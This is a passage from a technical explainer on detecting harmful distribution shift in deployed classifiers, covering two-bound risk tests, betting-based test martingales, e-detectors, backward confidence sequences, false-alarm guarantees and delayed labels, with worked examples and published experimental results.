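Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested their method on the two-Gaussian problem, with 1,000 source labels and a tolerance of 0.05. They tried 20 target shares of class 1, evenly spaced from 10% to 90%. For each share they drew 40 batches of 50 points, 2,000 in all, and repeated the whole process 250 times.

Alarms came more often and sooner as the shift grew more harmful. Variance-adaptive bounds had more power than Hoeffding's, and bounds obtained by betting had the most. The pattern was the same when the Brier score replaced the error rate and the test was for a relative increase of 10%.

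The calculation above suggests that a typical run with 2,000 labels and the predictably mixed empirical Bernstein bound should raise an alarm only once the share reaches about two thirds. Between 44% and that point, the shift is harmful but the test will often fail to raise an alarm.

In another simulation, the share of class 1 drifted from 25% to 85%, rising by 10 points after every 200 observations. The conjugate-mixture bound consistently detected the harmful rise in the running risk. The running risk again lagged behind the current error rate, which passed 0.177 after 400 observations, while the running risk passed it only after about 940. On a stream with a constant 75% share, the betting bound was tighter than the conjugate mixture only for small samples, so using a bound that handles drift lost little power there.

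The researchers also constructed an example of harmful covariate shift. Half the points lie near the origin and form one class, and the other half lie near a circle around it and form the other. In the source data, the outer points cover only an arc on the right, so a straight line separates the classes well. In the target data, they cover the whole circle, and the line misclassifies most of them, or roughly a third of all the data. With only 200 training points and 100 source points for the bound, the test detected that the error had risen by more than 10 percentage points after a small number of labels. A shift this large is easy to detect, so the result mainly shows that the test can be used without knowing which kind of shift has occurred.

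### Corrupted images

Podkopaev and Ramdas used a betting bound on the source and the conjugate mixture on the target in their digit and fog experiments. The corrupted digits came from the MNIST-C dataset, and the network received them in batches of 50. Clean digits caused no degradation, and only the "translate" corruption was consistently harmful.

This could have been a quirk of one network, so the researchers trained five networks in the same way and ran the monitor on 25 random orderings of the images for each. The "translate" corruption was harmful to all five. They connect this with an earlier finding that convolutional networks trained only on clean digits tend to fail under this corruption. The result may not hold for networks also trained on shifted digits.

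In the fog experiment on the CIFAR-10-C dataset, the network used to build the prediction sets was about 80.5% accurate on clean photographs. A label entered the prediction set if the probabilities of all labels the network considered more likely added up to less than a cut-off. The researchers used 1,000 images to choose the cut-off so that miscoverage would be at most 10% with probability at least 95%. They used another 1,000 images to compute the upper bound on source miscoverage, and the rest as the stream.

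Only the heaviest fog consistently exceeded the tolerance of 5 percentage points. The test adds this tolerance to the upper bound on measured miscoverage, not to the nominal 10%, so if the cautious cut-off makes the sets cover more than 90% of clean images, the alarm threshold is correspondingly lower.

Lighter fog made the prediction sets larger on average, which helped preserve coverage. This shift counts as benign when monitoring miscoverage, although larger sets are less useful. An operator who cares about set size would need to monitor a second loss, such as the share of all possible labels in the set.

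When the researchers aimed for 5% miscoverage instead of 10%, the heaviest fog was still the only level that was consistently harmful. These experiments show that the test can separate harmful corruptions from tolerable ones when labels are available immediately. The corruption was present from the start of the stream in each experiment, so they don't measure how quickly the test reacts to a change after months of normal operation.

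### The test in MAPIE

MAPIE, a Python library for measuring the uncertainty of predictions, now implements the two-bound test as a class named RiskMonitoring. Its tutorial *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* credits Podkopaev and Ramdas and applies the test to a simulated problem with two classes. In this example, a logistic regression has an upper bound of 0.080 on its source error, and the alarm threshold is 0.130, so the tolerance is 0.05.

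The tutorial then runs the monitor on three streams of 800 labelled points, in batches of 25. The monitor raises no alarm on the stable stream. The second stream shifts abruptly halfway through, and the monitor detects the shift shortly afterwards. The third drifts slowly, and the monitor detects the drift once enough evidence has accumulated. Each result comes from a single run, so the tutorial shows how to use the software but doesn't measure its error rates.

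A user can compute the threshold once and reuse it for other streams, or enter a fixed limit. Either way, the user has to supply true labels for at least some predictions. The tutorial refers users with few or no labels to later extensions of the method.

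## How does a test built from betting work?

The two-bound test estimates the target risk and compares the estimate with a limit. An operator can instead bet directly that the risk is above the limit.

Suppose the limit on miscoverage is 0.15. Before each true label arrives, the bettor may buy tickets at 0.15 each. A ticket pays 1 if the prediction set misses the label and 0 if it contains it. If the sets miss at most 15% of the time, a ticket pays no more than its price on average, so a large increase in the bettor's wealth is evidence that the sets miss more often than that.

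In general, let c be the limit, let Zᵢ be the loss at step i, between 0 and 1, and let the stake λᵢ be the number of tickets she buys per unit of wealth. Her wealth after t labels is

Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(Z₁ − c)) · (1 + λ₂(Z₂ − c)) · … · (1 + λₜ(Zₜ − c)).

As with any test martingale, the bettor chooses her stake λᵢ before she sees Zᵢ. The stake must be at least 0 and less than 1/c, because at 1/c she would spend all her money on tickets. The alarm sounds when her wealth reaches 1/α.

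### Why the wealth is a test supermartingale

Suppose the conditional risk never exceeds c, so that E(Zₜ | the past) ≤ c at every step. Wealth starts at 1. It stays positive, because Zₜ is at least 0 and each factor is therefore at least 1 − λₜc, which is above 0. The stake λₜ and the wealth Mₜ₋₁ are already fixed when step t begins, so

E(Mₜ | the past) = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(E(Zₜ | the past) − c)) ≤ Mₜ₋₁.

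The inequality holds because λₜ is not negative and the difference it multiplies is not positive. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

The proof doesn't assume that the losses are independent or that they share a distribution. It also works for any stakes, so a badly chosen stake can delay an alarm but can't raise the false-alarm rate.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* shows that every test martingale for the hypothesis that the conditional mean of a bounded loss equals c is a wealth process of this form, if negative stakes are also allowed. Choosing a martingale test for that hypothesis therefore means choosing the stakes.

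If the limit comes from an estimated source risk, the bettor can set c = U + ε, where U is the upper bound on the source risk from the two-bound test and ε is the tolerance. The total false-alarm probability is then at most α_S + α_T, as before.

### Choosing the stake

The usual aim is the fastest average growth of log wealth, a rule that John Kelly proposed for gamblers. For right-or-wrong losses with a true rate p above c, the best stake is

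λ = (p − c) / (c(1 − c)).

With this stake, a loss of 1 multiplies wealth by p/c and a loss of 0 multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − c). The bettor doesn't know p, so she has to learn the stake from past losses. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe several ways to do this:

- **Best stake in hindsight:** at each step, use the single stake that would have earned the most on all the losses so far. This performs very well but requires solving an equation at every step.
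- **Approximation:** use (μ̂ − c) / (σ̂² + (μ̂ − c)²), where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the past losses. The bettor stakes more when losses are far above the limit and when they vary little.
- **Diversification:** divide the starting capital among a grid of fixed stakes. With G stakes, log wealth is never more than ln G below that of the best one.

They also cap the stake at a half or three quarters of the maximum, because a bettor who spends everything on tickets loses it all at the first correct prediction and can never recover. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and 100 repetitions, the different rules earned similar amounts, so the choice between them may depend on computing time. Choosing sensible rather than careless stakes matters much more, and *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) calls the betting strategy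 the key component of the method's performance.

### Miscoverage of 25% against a limit of 15%

Suppose the sets now miss 25% of labels. The best stake is 0.10/(0.15 · 0.85) ≈ 0.78, so the bettor spends about 12% of her wealth on tickets at each step. A miss multiplies her wealth by 1.67 and a hit multiplies it by 0.88. Her log wealth grows on average by

g = 0.25 ln 1.67 + 0.75 ln 0.88 ≈ 0.034

per label. At α = 0.05 the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20, so it takes about 3.00/0.034, or 89 labels.

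After 100 labels with 25 misses, her wealth is about 29. With only 15 misses, it would be about 0.05.

| Method of betting | Gain in log wealth per label | Labels to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Best stake, 0.78 | 0.034 | about 89 |
| Approximate rule with the true mean and variance, 0.51 | 0.030 | about 99 |
| Stake of 2 | −0.019 | no alarm expected |
| Hoeffding process at its best λ | 0.020 | about 150 |
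| Empirical Bernstein process at its best λ | 0.020 | about 150 |

The last two rows use the exponential processes behind the confidence sequences in the previous section. They are slower because they lose money on average even when the risk is exactly at the limit, whereas the tickets break even on average there. The empirical Bernstein process has no advantage over Hoeffding's here because the variance at a miss rate of 25% is not far below its maximum.

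All these figures assume that the bettor knows the right stake from the first label. Having to learn one unknown rate usually lowers the logarithm of the bettor's wealth by about half the logarithm of the number of labels, which would raise the wait from 89 labels to roughly 160.

The same calculation works for the running example, where the error rate is 0.260 and the threshold U + ε is 0.202. With α_T = 0.025 and the best stake, an alarm takes about 380 labels, compared with about 640 for the conjugate mixture. Part of the difference again arises because the mixture needs extra labels for learning and this idealised bettor doesn't.

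### From bets to a confidence sequence

An alarm indicates that the risk is above the limit but not how far above. To find out, the operator can play one game for every candidate value m between 0 and 1, with tickets priced at m. At each time t, she keeps the values of m for which her wealth is still below 1/α. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that these sets form a confidence sequence if the conditional risk is constant.

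The true risk μ is rejected only if the bettor's wealth in the game with price μ ever reaches 1/α times its starting value. That game is fair, so by Ville's inequality this happens with probability at most α. The other games need no correction for multiple testing, because rejecting a wrong candidate is not an error.

If 25% of labels are misses and the bettor uses the best stake in each game, the lower end of the confidence sequence at α = 0.05 rises as follows:

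| Labels so far | Lower bound on miscoverage |
|---|---|
| 89 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |

With suitable stakes, such as one common stake capped separately in each game, the lower bound always passes 0.15 at the same label that brings the bettor's wealth in the 0.15 game to 20. With these stakes, tickets at a lower price can only earn more, so once she has rejected 0.15 she has also rejected every smaller value. An operator who only wants an alarm can therefore play just one game, at the limit.

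To give the interval an upper end as well, the bettor has to put part of her capital on the risk being below m. If she splits her capital equally, she needs about 20 more labels in this example. A monitor for harm can avoid this because it needs only the lower end.

In the paper's simulations, the betting intervals were about as wide as the older ones for a fair coin and much narrower for skewed data with low variance. Some stake rules can in theory leave a gap in the set of candidates, but producing one required a specially constructed case.

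### Low total losses don't protect against an alarm

The guarantee requires the conditional risk to stay within the limit at every step. It isn't enough for the running risk to stay within the limit.

Suppose the risk is 0 for the first 1,000 predictions and 0.30 for the next 1,000. The running risk rises throughout the second half but reaches only 0.15 by the last prediction, so the running-risk hypothesis is true. If a bettor stakes nothing in the first half and 1.18 in the second, the natural log of her wealth grows by an average of 0.072 per label in the second half. Her wealth reaches 20 about 42 labels into that half and around 10³¹ by the end.

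The alarm is correct under the conditional-risk hypothesis and false under the running-risk hypothesis.

The bettor wins here by raising her stake after the good period. If her stakes never rise, the test also controls false alarms under the running-risk hypothesis. To see why, assume independent losses and let Rᵢ be the risk at step i. Dividing each factor of Mₜ by its expected value, 1 + λᵢ(Rᵢ − c), turns Mₜ into a test martingale. So Mₜ is that martingale multiplied by the product of the expected values. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the logarithm of this product is at most

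λ₁(R₁ − c) + … + λₜ(Rₜ − c).

If the running risk has never exceeded c, the unweighted sum of the differences Rᵢ − c has never been positive. If the weights never increase, the weighted sum can't be positive either, for the same reason as with the predictably mixed bounds. Wealth therefore never exceeds the test martingale, and Ville's inequality applies. A constant stake satisfies the condition, and so does capital divided among several constant stakes. However, such a bettor keeps buying tickets during good periods and loses money on them.

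An adaptive bettor's result on this stream depends on which past losses she uses to compute μ̂. If she uses all of them, μ̂ stays below 0.15 for almost the whole stream, so she stakes little or nothing and raises no alarm. If she uses only the last 50, μ̂ passes 0.15 about 25 labels into the second half and she begins to bet. Both rules test the same hypothesis, but only the second is likely to detect this violation.

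### Are clustered misses a harm?

A conditional-risk test can also reject when the risk at every step, averaged over all possible histories, is well within the limit. In the stream with clustered misses, the long-run miss rate is 10%, but a set misses with probability 50% right after a miss. Suppose the limit is again 15% and the bettor bets only after a miss. Her best stake is 2.75, which multiplies her wealth by 3.33 if the next set misses and by 0.59 if it doesn't. Her log wealth grows by 0.337 per bet on average. Since she bets at one step in ten, it grows by about 0.034 per step, and she needs about 89 steps to raise an alarm at α = 0.05, just as long as for the sets with a steady miss rate of 25%.

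However, she has to know which past losses to base her bets on. If she applied the approximate rule to all of them, the average would be about 10% and she would stake nothing most of the time. Using only the last ten outcomes hardly helps. When two or more of them are misses, the next set misses about 17% of the time, which leaves almost no profit at a price of 0.15.

The clustering can reasonably be called harmful, because the operator sees each miss and could warn the doctor who receives the next set. But a user who makes thousands of small decisions may care only about the total number of misses, which is as promised. Retraining may not help if the clusters come from something outside the model, such as a scanner that sometimes fails for a few minutes.

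Whether the alarm is useful depends mainly on whether anyone can act between one prediction and the next. If labels arrive a month later, nobody can use the last outcome to improve the next prediction set, and the operator would do better to monitor the average.

This alarm resembles the exchangeability alarms that fire on harmless dependence, but it has a tolerance. If a set missed with probability 14% after a miss and 9.6% after a hit, the average miss rate would still be 10%. The stream would not be exchangeable, but the conditional risk would never exceed 15%, so no bettor could expect to profit from the tickets.

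### One wealth process for each decision threshold

Many models use a threshold to turn a score into a decision. For example, an outlier detector flags an input when its outlier score is at least ψ. Raising ψ flags fewer normal inputs but misses more outliers. Timans and colleagues monitor all candidate thresholds at once. They compute the loss each would have produced on the same stream and run a separate wealth process for each.

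At any time, the thresholds not yet rejected are those with wealth below 1/α, though remaining in this set doesn't prove a threshold safe. If the set keeps its size, the operator still has stable settings to choose from. If it becomes empty, no threshold keeps the risk within the limit and the model itself needs an update.

The set resembles the confidence sequence above, but it has a weaker guarantee. In the confidence sequence, only one candidate is the true mean, so only one game can produce an error. Here every threshold has its own risk, and dozens may be within the limit at once, each with a probability of up to α of raising a false alarm. An operator who always switches to the lowest surviving threshold, for example, has no guarantee for the sequence of thresholds she uses.

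A Bonferroni correction would restore a joint guarantee. The percentages in the paper's results imply a grid of 101 thresholds, so at α = 0.10 each process would have to reach a wealth of 1,010 instead of 10. This triples the log wealth required, so reaching it would take roughly three times as long.

Timans and colleagues also prove that the test must eventually raise an alarm if the conditional risk is above the limit at all but finitely many steps. They assume that the excess doesn't shrink towards zero and that the bettor keeps staking something.

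### Rolling risk control as an additive bet

A monitor tells the operator that something is wrong, but some methods adjust the predictions instead. One is rolling risk control, which Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2023. It changes a parameter ψ that sets the size of the prediction sets after every label:

new ψ = old ψ + γ · (loss − c).

With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.10, a miss raises ψ by 0.009 and makes the next set larger. A hit lowers ψ by 0.001. The changes cancel when one set in ten misses, so the miss rate settles near the limit in the long run.

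Timans and colleagues point out that ψ is also the wealth of a bettor who always stakes the same amount, γ, instead of a share of her capital, so her gains add up instead of multiplying. A monitor would stop and raise an alarm when this wealth became large, while rolling risk control uses it to enlarge the prediction sets. Rolling risk control works only if a larger ψ always lowers the risk. That is true when ψ sets the size of a prediction set, but not when it sets an outlier threshold, where raising ψ reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The guarantee also applies to the long-run average and doesn't fix the probability of a false alarm.

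An alarm can also use additive wealth, but this wealth can become negative, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. The bound that Timans and colleagues give in their appendix holds only at a single time fixed in advance, so it is weaker than the false-alarm guarantee for multiplicative wealth, although they state that the two guarantees are the same.

### Experiments on images and turbines

They tested the method on three streams, with a limit of 10%, α = 0.10 and 50 repetitions.

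- **Outlier detection:** a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs had to flag images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The share of house numbers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The loss was 1 for a missed outlier or a wrongly flagged photograph.
- **Satellite images:** a network learned to classify buildings and land use from the first 11 years of the Functional Map of the World dataset. The stream came from the next five years, with 365 images drawn from each. The researchers monitored the miscoverage of sets containing every label with a probability above ψ. Miscoverage fell slightly in the second year and then rose sharply.
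- **Ship turbines:** a random forest learned to predict the wear of a gas turbine's compressor from its healthy early state. The stream of about 12,000 recordings followed the compressor as it decayed. The monitored risk was the miscoverage of intervals reaching ψ above and below the prediction.

The multiplicative bettor used the approximate stake rule, capped at half of the maximum. The researchers compared it with an additive bettor, an empirical Bernstein process, and a plain running average that raises an alarm when it passes 10%. The table gives the mean delay, in steps, between the true risk crossing the limit and the alarm, with one label per step.

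| Stream | Observations used | Multiplicative | Additive | Empirical Bernstein | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | all | 563 | 694 | 807 | 408 |
| Outliers | last 50 | 349 | 444 | 833 | 77 |
| Satellite images | all | 262 | 340 | 324 | 166 |
| Satellite images | last 50 | 239 | 309 | 334 | 101 |
| Turbines | all | 1,416 | 1,469 | 3,527 | 1,373 |
| Turbines | last 50 | 394 | 438 | 1,077 | 146 |

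The running average was the fastest in every row, but it makes no allowance for random variation. With the 50-step window, it raised false alarms in more than 10% of repetitions for 71% of the outlier thresholds, 6% of the satellite thresholds and 9% of the turbine thresholds. The other three methods raised no false alarms in any of these settings, and the multiplicative bettor was always the fastest of the three. The delays varied widely between thresholds and repetitions. For satellite images with the 50-step window, the standard deviation of the multiplicative bettor's delay was 284 steps, more than the mean.

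The window helped most on the turbines, where it cut her delay by almost three quarters. The guarantee proved above still holds if the window only limits the data she uses to set her stakes. But if it also drops old factors from her wealth, each step in effect starts a new bettor, and the 10% limit no longer covers all of them together.

Batches shorten the delay in steps but not necessarily in labels. In the outlier experiment with the 50-step window, batches of 10 reduced the delay from 349 steps to 176, but those 176 steps used 1,760 labels.

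The experiments don't settle whether betting is better than the two-bound test. The running average in the table lacks the confidence margins that Podkopaev and Ramdas add, so its false alarms aren't evidence against their method. The empirical Bernstein process is the closest competitor to their test, but it uses the predictably mixed version rather than the conjugate mixture they recommend for a changing risk.

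## How long can a harmful shift go unnoticed?

In experiments by Timans and colleagues, the mean delay of the same betting test ranged from 239 to 1,416 steps. Some shifts are harder to detect than others, and a long benign period before a shift can also delay the alarm. We first consider the case with no benign period, where the harmful shift begins with the first label.

### Excess, variance, error level and source sample

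The rule of thumb for the time to alarm, ln(1/α)/g, can be written in terms of the excess and the variance. If the risk exceeds the limit by a small amount Δ, the loss has variance σ² and the bettor uses the best stake, then g is about Δ²/(2σ²), so

time to alarm ≈ 2σ² ln(1/α) / Δ².

The table uses the exact growth rates for right-or-wrong losses.

| Case | Limit | Risk after the shift | α | Labels to alarm |
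|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage example from the previous section | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 89 |
| Half the excess | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | about 330 |
| Same excess, lower variance | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 | about 25 |
| Same excess, higher variance | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | about 150 |
| Stricter error level | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.01 | about 140 |

The size of the excess again matters far more than the error level.

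A larger source sample shortens the delay by lowering the limit. In the running example, the error rate rises to 0.260 and the tolerance is 0.05. If the operator knew the source error rate exactly, the limit would be 0.177, and a bettor with α_T = 0.025 would need about 170 labels. With 10,000 source labels, the limit is about 0.185 and the bettor needs about 220 labels, compared with the earlier 380 for 1,000 source labels.

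### How a long benign period slows the alarm

Suppose a model's miscoverage is 0.10 for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 0.30, and the limit on the running risk is 0.15. By the time of the jump, the expected number of misses is 500 below what the limit allows. Each later step uses up 0.15 of that margin, so the running risk needs another 3,333 steps to reach the limit. In general, after T benign steps the number is

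T · (limit − old risk) / (new risk − limit).

After 100,000 benign steps, the wait would be 33,333 steps. A better confidence sequence can't shorten it, because the running-risk hypothesis remains true until the wait ends. The two-bound test then needs roughly 900 more labels before its lower bound also passes 0.15.

A betting test has a different problem. Suppose the limit is again 0.15, and the bettor holds her stake at 0.78, the best one for a miss rate of 0.25. For the first 1,000 labels, the miss rate is only 0.12. With the same factors as before, her log wealth changes on average by

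0.12 ln 1.67 + 0.88 ln 0.88 ≈ −0.049

per label, and she loses about 49 in total. If the miss rate then rises to 0.25, she gains 0.034 per label. She has to recover the 49 and earn another 3, which takes about 1,530 labels instead of 89.

Timans and colleagues give a general formula for this effect. They consider a single change after T labels, a fixed stake λ, and a risk that afterwards exceeds the limit c by a constant Δ. In the worst case, every loss before the change is 0. The delay is then of order (ln(1/α) + T)/(λΔ), and their proof contains a more precise version:

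delay ≈ ln(1/α)/(λΔ) + Tc/Δ.

The derivation replaces ln(1 + x) with x, which is accurate only for small stakes. This understates the bettor's losses before the change and overstates her gains after it. With a stake of 0.1 and T = 1,000, the formula gives 1,800 labels and an exact calculation gives 2,000. With a stake of 0.78, the formula gives about 1,540 and the exact calculation gives about 3,790. So the formula describes how the delay grows with T, but it isn't a safe upper limit for a bettor who uses the best stake.

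### How much do adaptive stakes help?

A bettor can avoid most of these losses by betting only when recent data justify it. The previous section's approximate stake rule gives a negative stake when the average past loss is below the limit, and Timans and colleagues set such stakes to 0. The table gives approximate delays for the same rise in the miss rate from 0.12 to 0.25, with α = 0.05.

| How she sets the stake | Delay after 1,000 benign labels | Delay after 10,000 benign labels |
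|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.78 | 1,530 | 14,500 |
| Approximate rule, all past losses | 680 | 4,100 |
| Approximate rule, last 50 losses | 200 | 900 |

If she averages all past losses, she keeps nearly all her wealth during the benign period. After 1,000 benign labels, however, her average takes another 300 labels to pass 0.15, and she doesn't start betting until it does.

If she uses only the last 50 labels, she reacts within about a dozen labels. But with so few labels, their average exceeds 0.15 by chance about a quarter of the time during the benign period. She then bets and usually loses, so her log wealth falls by about 2 per 1,000 labels. Adaptive stakes therefore shorten the delay a great deal, but it still grows in proportion to the length of a long benign period.

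### Starting a new test at every step

The delay would stop growing if a new test, with no past losses to recover, started at the same time as the shift. The operator doesn't know when the shift will begin, but she can start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any of them rejects. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this method, which Lorden published in 1971. Lorden proved that if each test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the average time until the first false alarm from any of them is at least 1/α.

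The operator must now choose a much smaller α. At α = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least 20. To raise that guarantee to 100,000, she needs α = 0.00001, and each test must reach a wealth of 100,000 instead of 20. In the miscoverage example, the test that starts with the shift then takes ln(100,000)/0.034, or about 340 labels. This is longer than 89, but it doesn't depend on whether the shift follows a thousand benign labels or a million.

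If the limit comes from a source sample, an upper bound U that is too low affects all the tests at once, and false alarms may be much more frequent than expected from Lorden's theorem.

Restarting also makes a running-risk test require the risk at every step to be within the limit, because the average risk since every possible starting point, including the latest step, now has to stay within it. In the example with 10,000 good steps, a bettor who starts at the jump to 0.30 needs about 160 labels to reach a wealth of 100,000, while the running risk takes 3,333 labels to reach the limit. An operator who cares only about total errors has no reason to restart, because the total is still acceptable after those 160 labels.

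### E-detectors

Running thousands of tests side by side would be expensive, but there is a shortcut if all the bettors use the same stake at each step. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, add up the wealth of all the bettors and monitor the total. If Lₙ is the factor by which step n multiplies wealth, here 1 + λₙ(Zₙ − c), the total follows the rule

Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

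The 1 is the starting capital of the newest bettor. With a stake of 0.78, a hit on the first label gives a total of 0.88. A second hit gives 0.88 · 1.88 ≈ 1.66, and a miss on the third label gives 1.67 · 2.66 ≈ 4.43. The total can't fall below 0.88, however long the benign period lasts, because a new bettor adds 1 unit at every step.

The false-alarm guarantee has a short proof. Suppose the conditional risk never exceeds the limit. By the time τ at which the operator stops, the bettors have received τ units between them. Their games are fair or unfavourable, so their expected total is at most the expected amount paid in:

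E(M_τ) ≤ E(τ).

Shin and colleagues call a non-negative process an e-detector if it has this property for every stopping rule. If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, then M_τ is at least 1/α at the alarm, so E(τ) must also be at least 1/α. As with a single bettor, the losses may be dependent and their distribution may change.

A second version keeps only the richest bettor, with the rule Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1). This generalizes CUSUM, a classical method for detecting a change between two known distributions. The first version's sum is never smaller than its largest term, so with the same threshold it raises its alarm at least as early. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the first version when the data before the change may drift and 1/α is the only justifiable threshold.

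The bettor still has to choose a stake without knowing the new risk. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so she can run the rule with ten different stakes and average the results. Averaging lowers the log of the total by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 compared with the best of the ten, which means at most about 70 extra labels in the miscoverage example.

Shin and colleagues applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over the seasons from 2010–11 to 2017–18. They used the point difference in each game to detect an improvement from an average of −1 or below to one above +1. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points. They set α to 0.001, so that a false alarm would take at least 1,000 games on average, or more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. A risk monitor would use the same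 calculation with losses in place of point differences, and would treat a rise in the average loss as harmful.

### Backward confidence sequences

An operator who prefers to estimate the risk can read the data backwards. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, use the following procedure at each time n:

1. Build a confidence sequence for the mean from the observations in their usual order.
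2. Build a new one from the same observations in reverse, starting with the latest.
3. Raise an alarm if an interval from the first and an interval from the second have no value in common.

If nothing has changed, both sequences should contain the same mean. After a change, the backward intervals computed only from new data move towards the new mean, while the early forward intervals still contain the old one.

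If nothing has changed, an alarm by time N requires an error in the forward sequence or in one of the N backward ones. If each has an error level of α, the probability of a false alarm by time N is at most (N + 1)α, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2.

For α below 0.5, the expected detection delay is at most 3u/(1 − α), where u is the smallest number of observations after the change for which the combined width of the backward interval and the forward interval at the change is less than the gap between the two means. This bound assumes independent draws from one distribution before the change and from another after it, and that the forward sequence has made no error up to the change, which has probability at least 1 − α. A longer benign period narrows the forward interval, so it can only reduce u. If the benign period is too short, the forward interval may still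 be wider than the gap when the change comes, and the bound then gives no result.

For bounded losses and a known mean before the change, Shekhar and Ramdas show that the expected delay is at most a constant times

σ² · (ln(1/Δ) + ln(1/α)) / Δ²,

where σ² is the variance after the change and Δ is the gap between the two means. This is nearly the rule of thumb for betting, with an extra term ln(1/Δ). The constant is unspecified, so the result describes how the delay scales but doesn't predict a number of labels.

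Another detector uses only forward intervals and raises an alarm when two of them don't overlap. Its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, but its delay grows roughly as √T. The interval after n observations estimates the average over the whole stream, so a few new observations hardly move it.

In one simulated run with α = 0.01, the mean of bounded data rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after 800 observations, and the backward method raised an alarm 63 observations later. There was no false alarm in the first 800 observations, although the theorem guarantees an average of only 48.5 before a false alarm at this α, so the guarantee seems very conservative.

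Shekhar and Ramdas apply the method to harmful shift by using only upper bounds in the forward direction and only lower bounds in the backward direction, so a fall in the risk causes no alarm. They tested this on a classifier for two equally common classes whose centres rotated after 800 observations, which raised the error rate by about 0.16. They report that the average detection delay was inversely proportional to the square of the rise, as expected.

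As described, this version has no tolerance, so it responds to any rise in the risk. Like an exchangeability test without source data, it can also miss a model that was bad from the first day. An operator can fix both problems by replacing the forward bound with a limit such as U + ε. She then calculates a lower bound on the average loss over every recent stretch of labels, such as the last 10 or the last 100, and raises an alarm if any of these bounds exceeds the limit.

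The backward method takes more computation than an e-detector because the operator has to rebuild the backward sequence at every step. However, it also estimates when the shift began and how large it was. Shekhar and Ramdas support these estimates only with simulations.

### What the two false-alarm guarantees mean over several years

The original tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Restarting them replaces this guarantee with a long average time between false alarms, so false alarms can accumulate over years of use.

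Suppose a company runs 100 models, each receives 1,000 labels a day, and none ever exceeds its limit. Under the first guarantee with α = 0.05, the company should expect at most five models ever to raise a false alarm. Under the second guarantee, with an average of at least 365,000 labels between false alarms, each model could raise about one a year, so the company could have about 100 a year to investigate.

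A bound on the average wait for a false alarm would still allow many early alarms balanced by a few very long waits. E-detectors prevent this. Saha and Ramdas (2026) state in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that, with a threshold of A, the probability of a false alarm within the first m labels is at most m/A. For each model in the example, this bound is 30,000/365,000, or about 8%, for the first 30 days.

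The operator can also start a new bettor at every step and keep the first guarantee. Each new bettor receives a share of a single unit instead of a full unit, and the shares shrink so that their sum never exceeds 1. The total wealth is then an ordinary test supermartingale, so if the operator raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. However, a bettor who starts late has little capital and takes longer to reach the threshold. Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

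Saha and Ramdas make the share at step s proportional to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²). We can use these shares to compare the methods on the same shift from 0.12 to 0.25, with a limit of 0.15 and a stake of 0.78.

| Method | False-alarm guarantee | Delay after 1,000 benign labels | Delay after 365,000 benign labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor throughout | at most 5%, ever | 1,530 | about 530,000 |
| New bettor at every step, full unit each | average of at least 365,000 labels | about 380 | about 380 |
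| New bettor at every step, shrinking shares | at most 5%, ever | about 430 | about 640 |

After a good year, a single bettor with a fixed stake would take almost a year and a half to detect the shift. Both kinds of restart would detect it within a day, so for a large shift the stricter guarantee delays detection by only a few hours. The delay is longer for small excesses. If the miss rate rose only to 0.16, restarts with full units would take about 33 days and restarts with shrinking shares about 56, even with the best stake for that rate.

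Saha and Ramdas prove a similar result for changes in the mean of data with light tails, when the old mean, the new mean and the direction of the change are all unknown. If the change comes late enough, the delay is at most about ln(1/α) divided by the information per observation, which for normal data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm adds a term of order ln T to the numerator.

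In their setting, the stricter guarantee also makes the expected delay infinite. A stream that has always followed the new distribution contains no change, so the probability that the test never raises an alarm on it must be at least 1 − α. A stream that switches to that distribution after finitely many steps differs only at the start, so the probability of no alarm is still above zero. Saha and Ramdas therefore give a bound that holds with high probability.

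A risk monitor with a stated limit doesn't have this problem. A stream whose risk has always been 0.25 already violates a limit of 0.15, so an alarm on it isn't a false alarm. The expected delay is then finite for any time of change, although with shrinking shares it grows slowly as the change comes later.

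## What if true labels are late, few or missing?

The delays calculated so far are measured in labelled predictions, and labels can arrive late. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Other labels never arrive, because nobody has the time or money to find out the right answer. The inputs are available immediately, but an operator can't detect harm from them alone without further assumptions.

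### Why the inputs are not enough

In the running example, 25% of source inputs come from the normal distribution centred at +1 and the rest from the one centred at −1. Suppose that in deployment 60% come from the distribution centred at +1. Two different changes could produce exactly these inputs:

- **Label shift:** 60% of points now belong to class 1, and each class looks the same as before. The error rate is 0.061 + 0.265 · 0.60 ≈ 0.220.
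- **Covariate shift:** a point at x belongs to class 1 with the same probability as at the source, e²ˣ/(3 + e²ˣ). Averaging the classifier's chance of error over the new inputs gives about 0.164.

The limit is 0.177, so the label shift is harmful and the covariate shift is benign. Collecting more inputs wouldn't help distinguish them, because both shifts produce the same input distribution. An exchangeability test on the inputs could detect a change, but couldn't identify which shift caused it.

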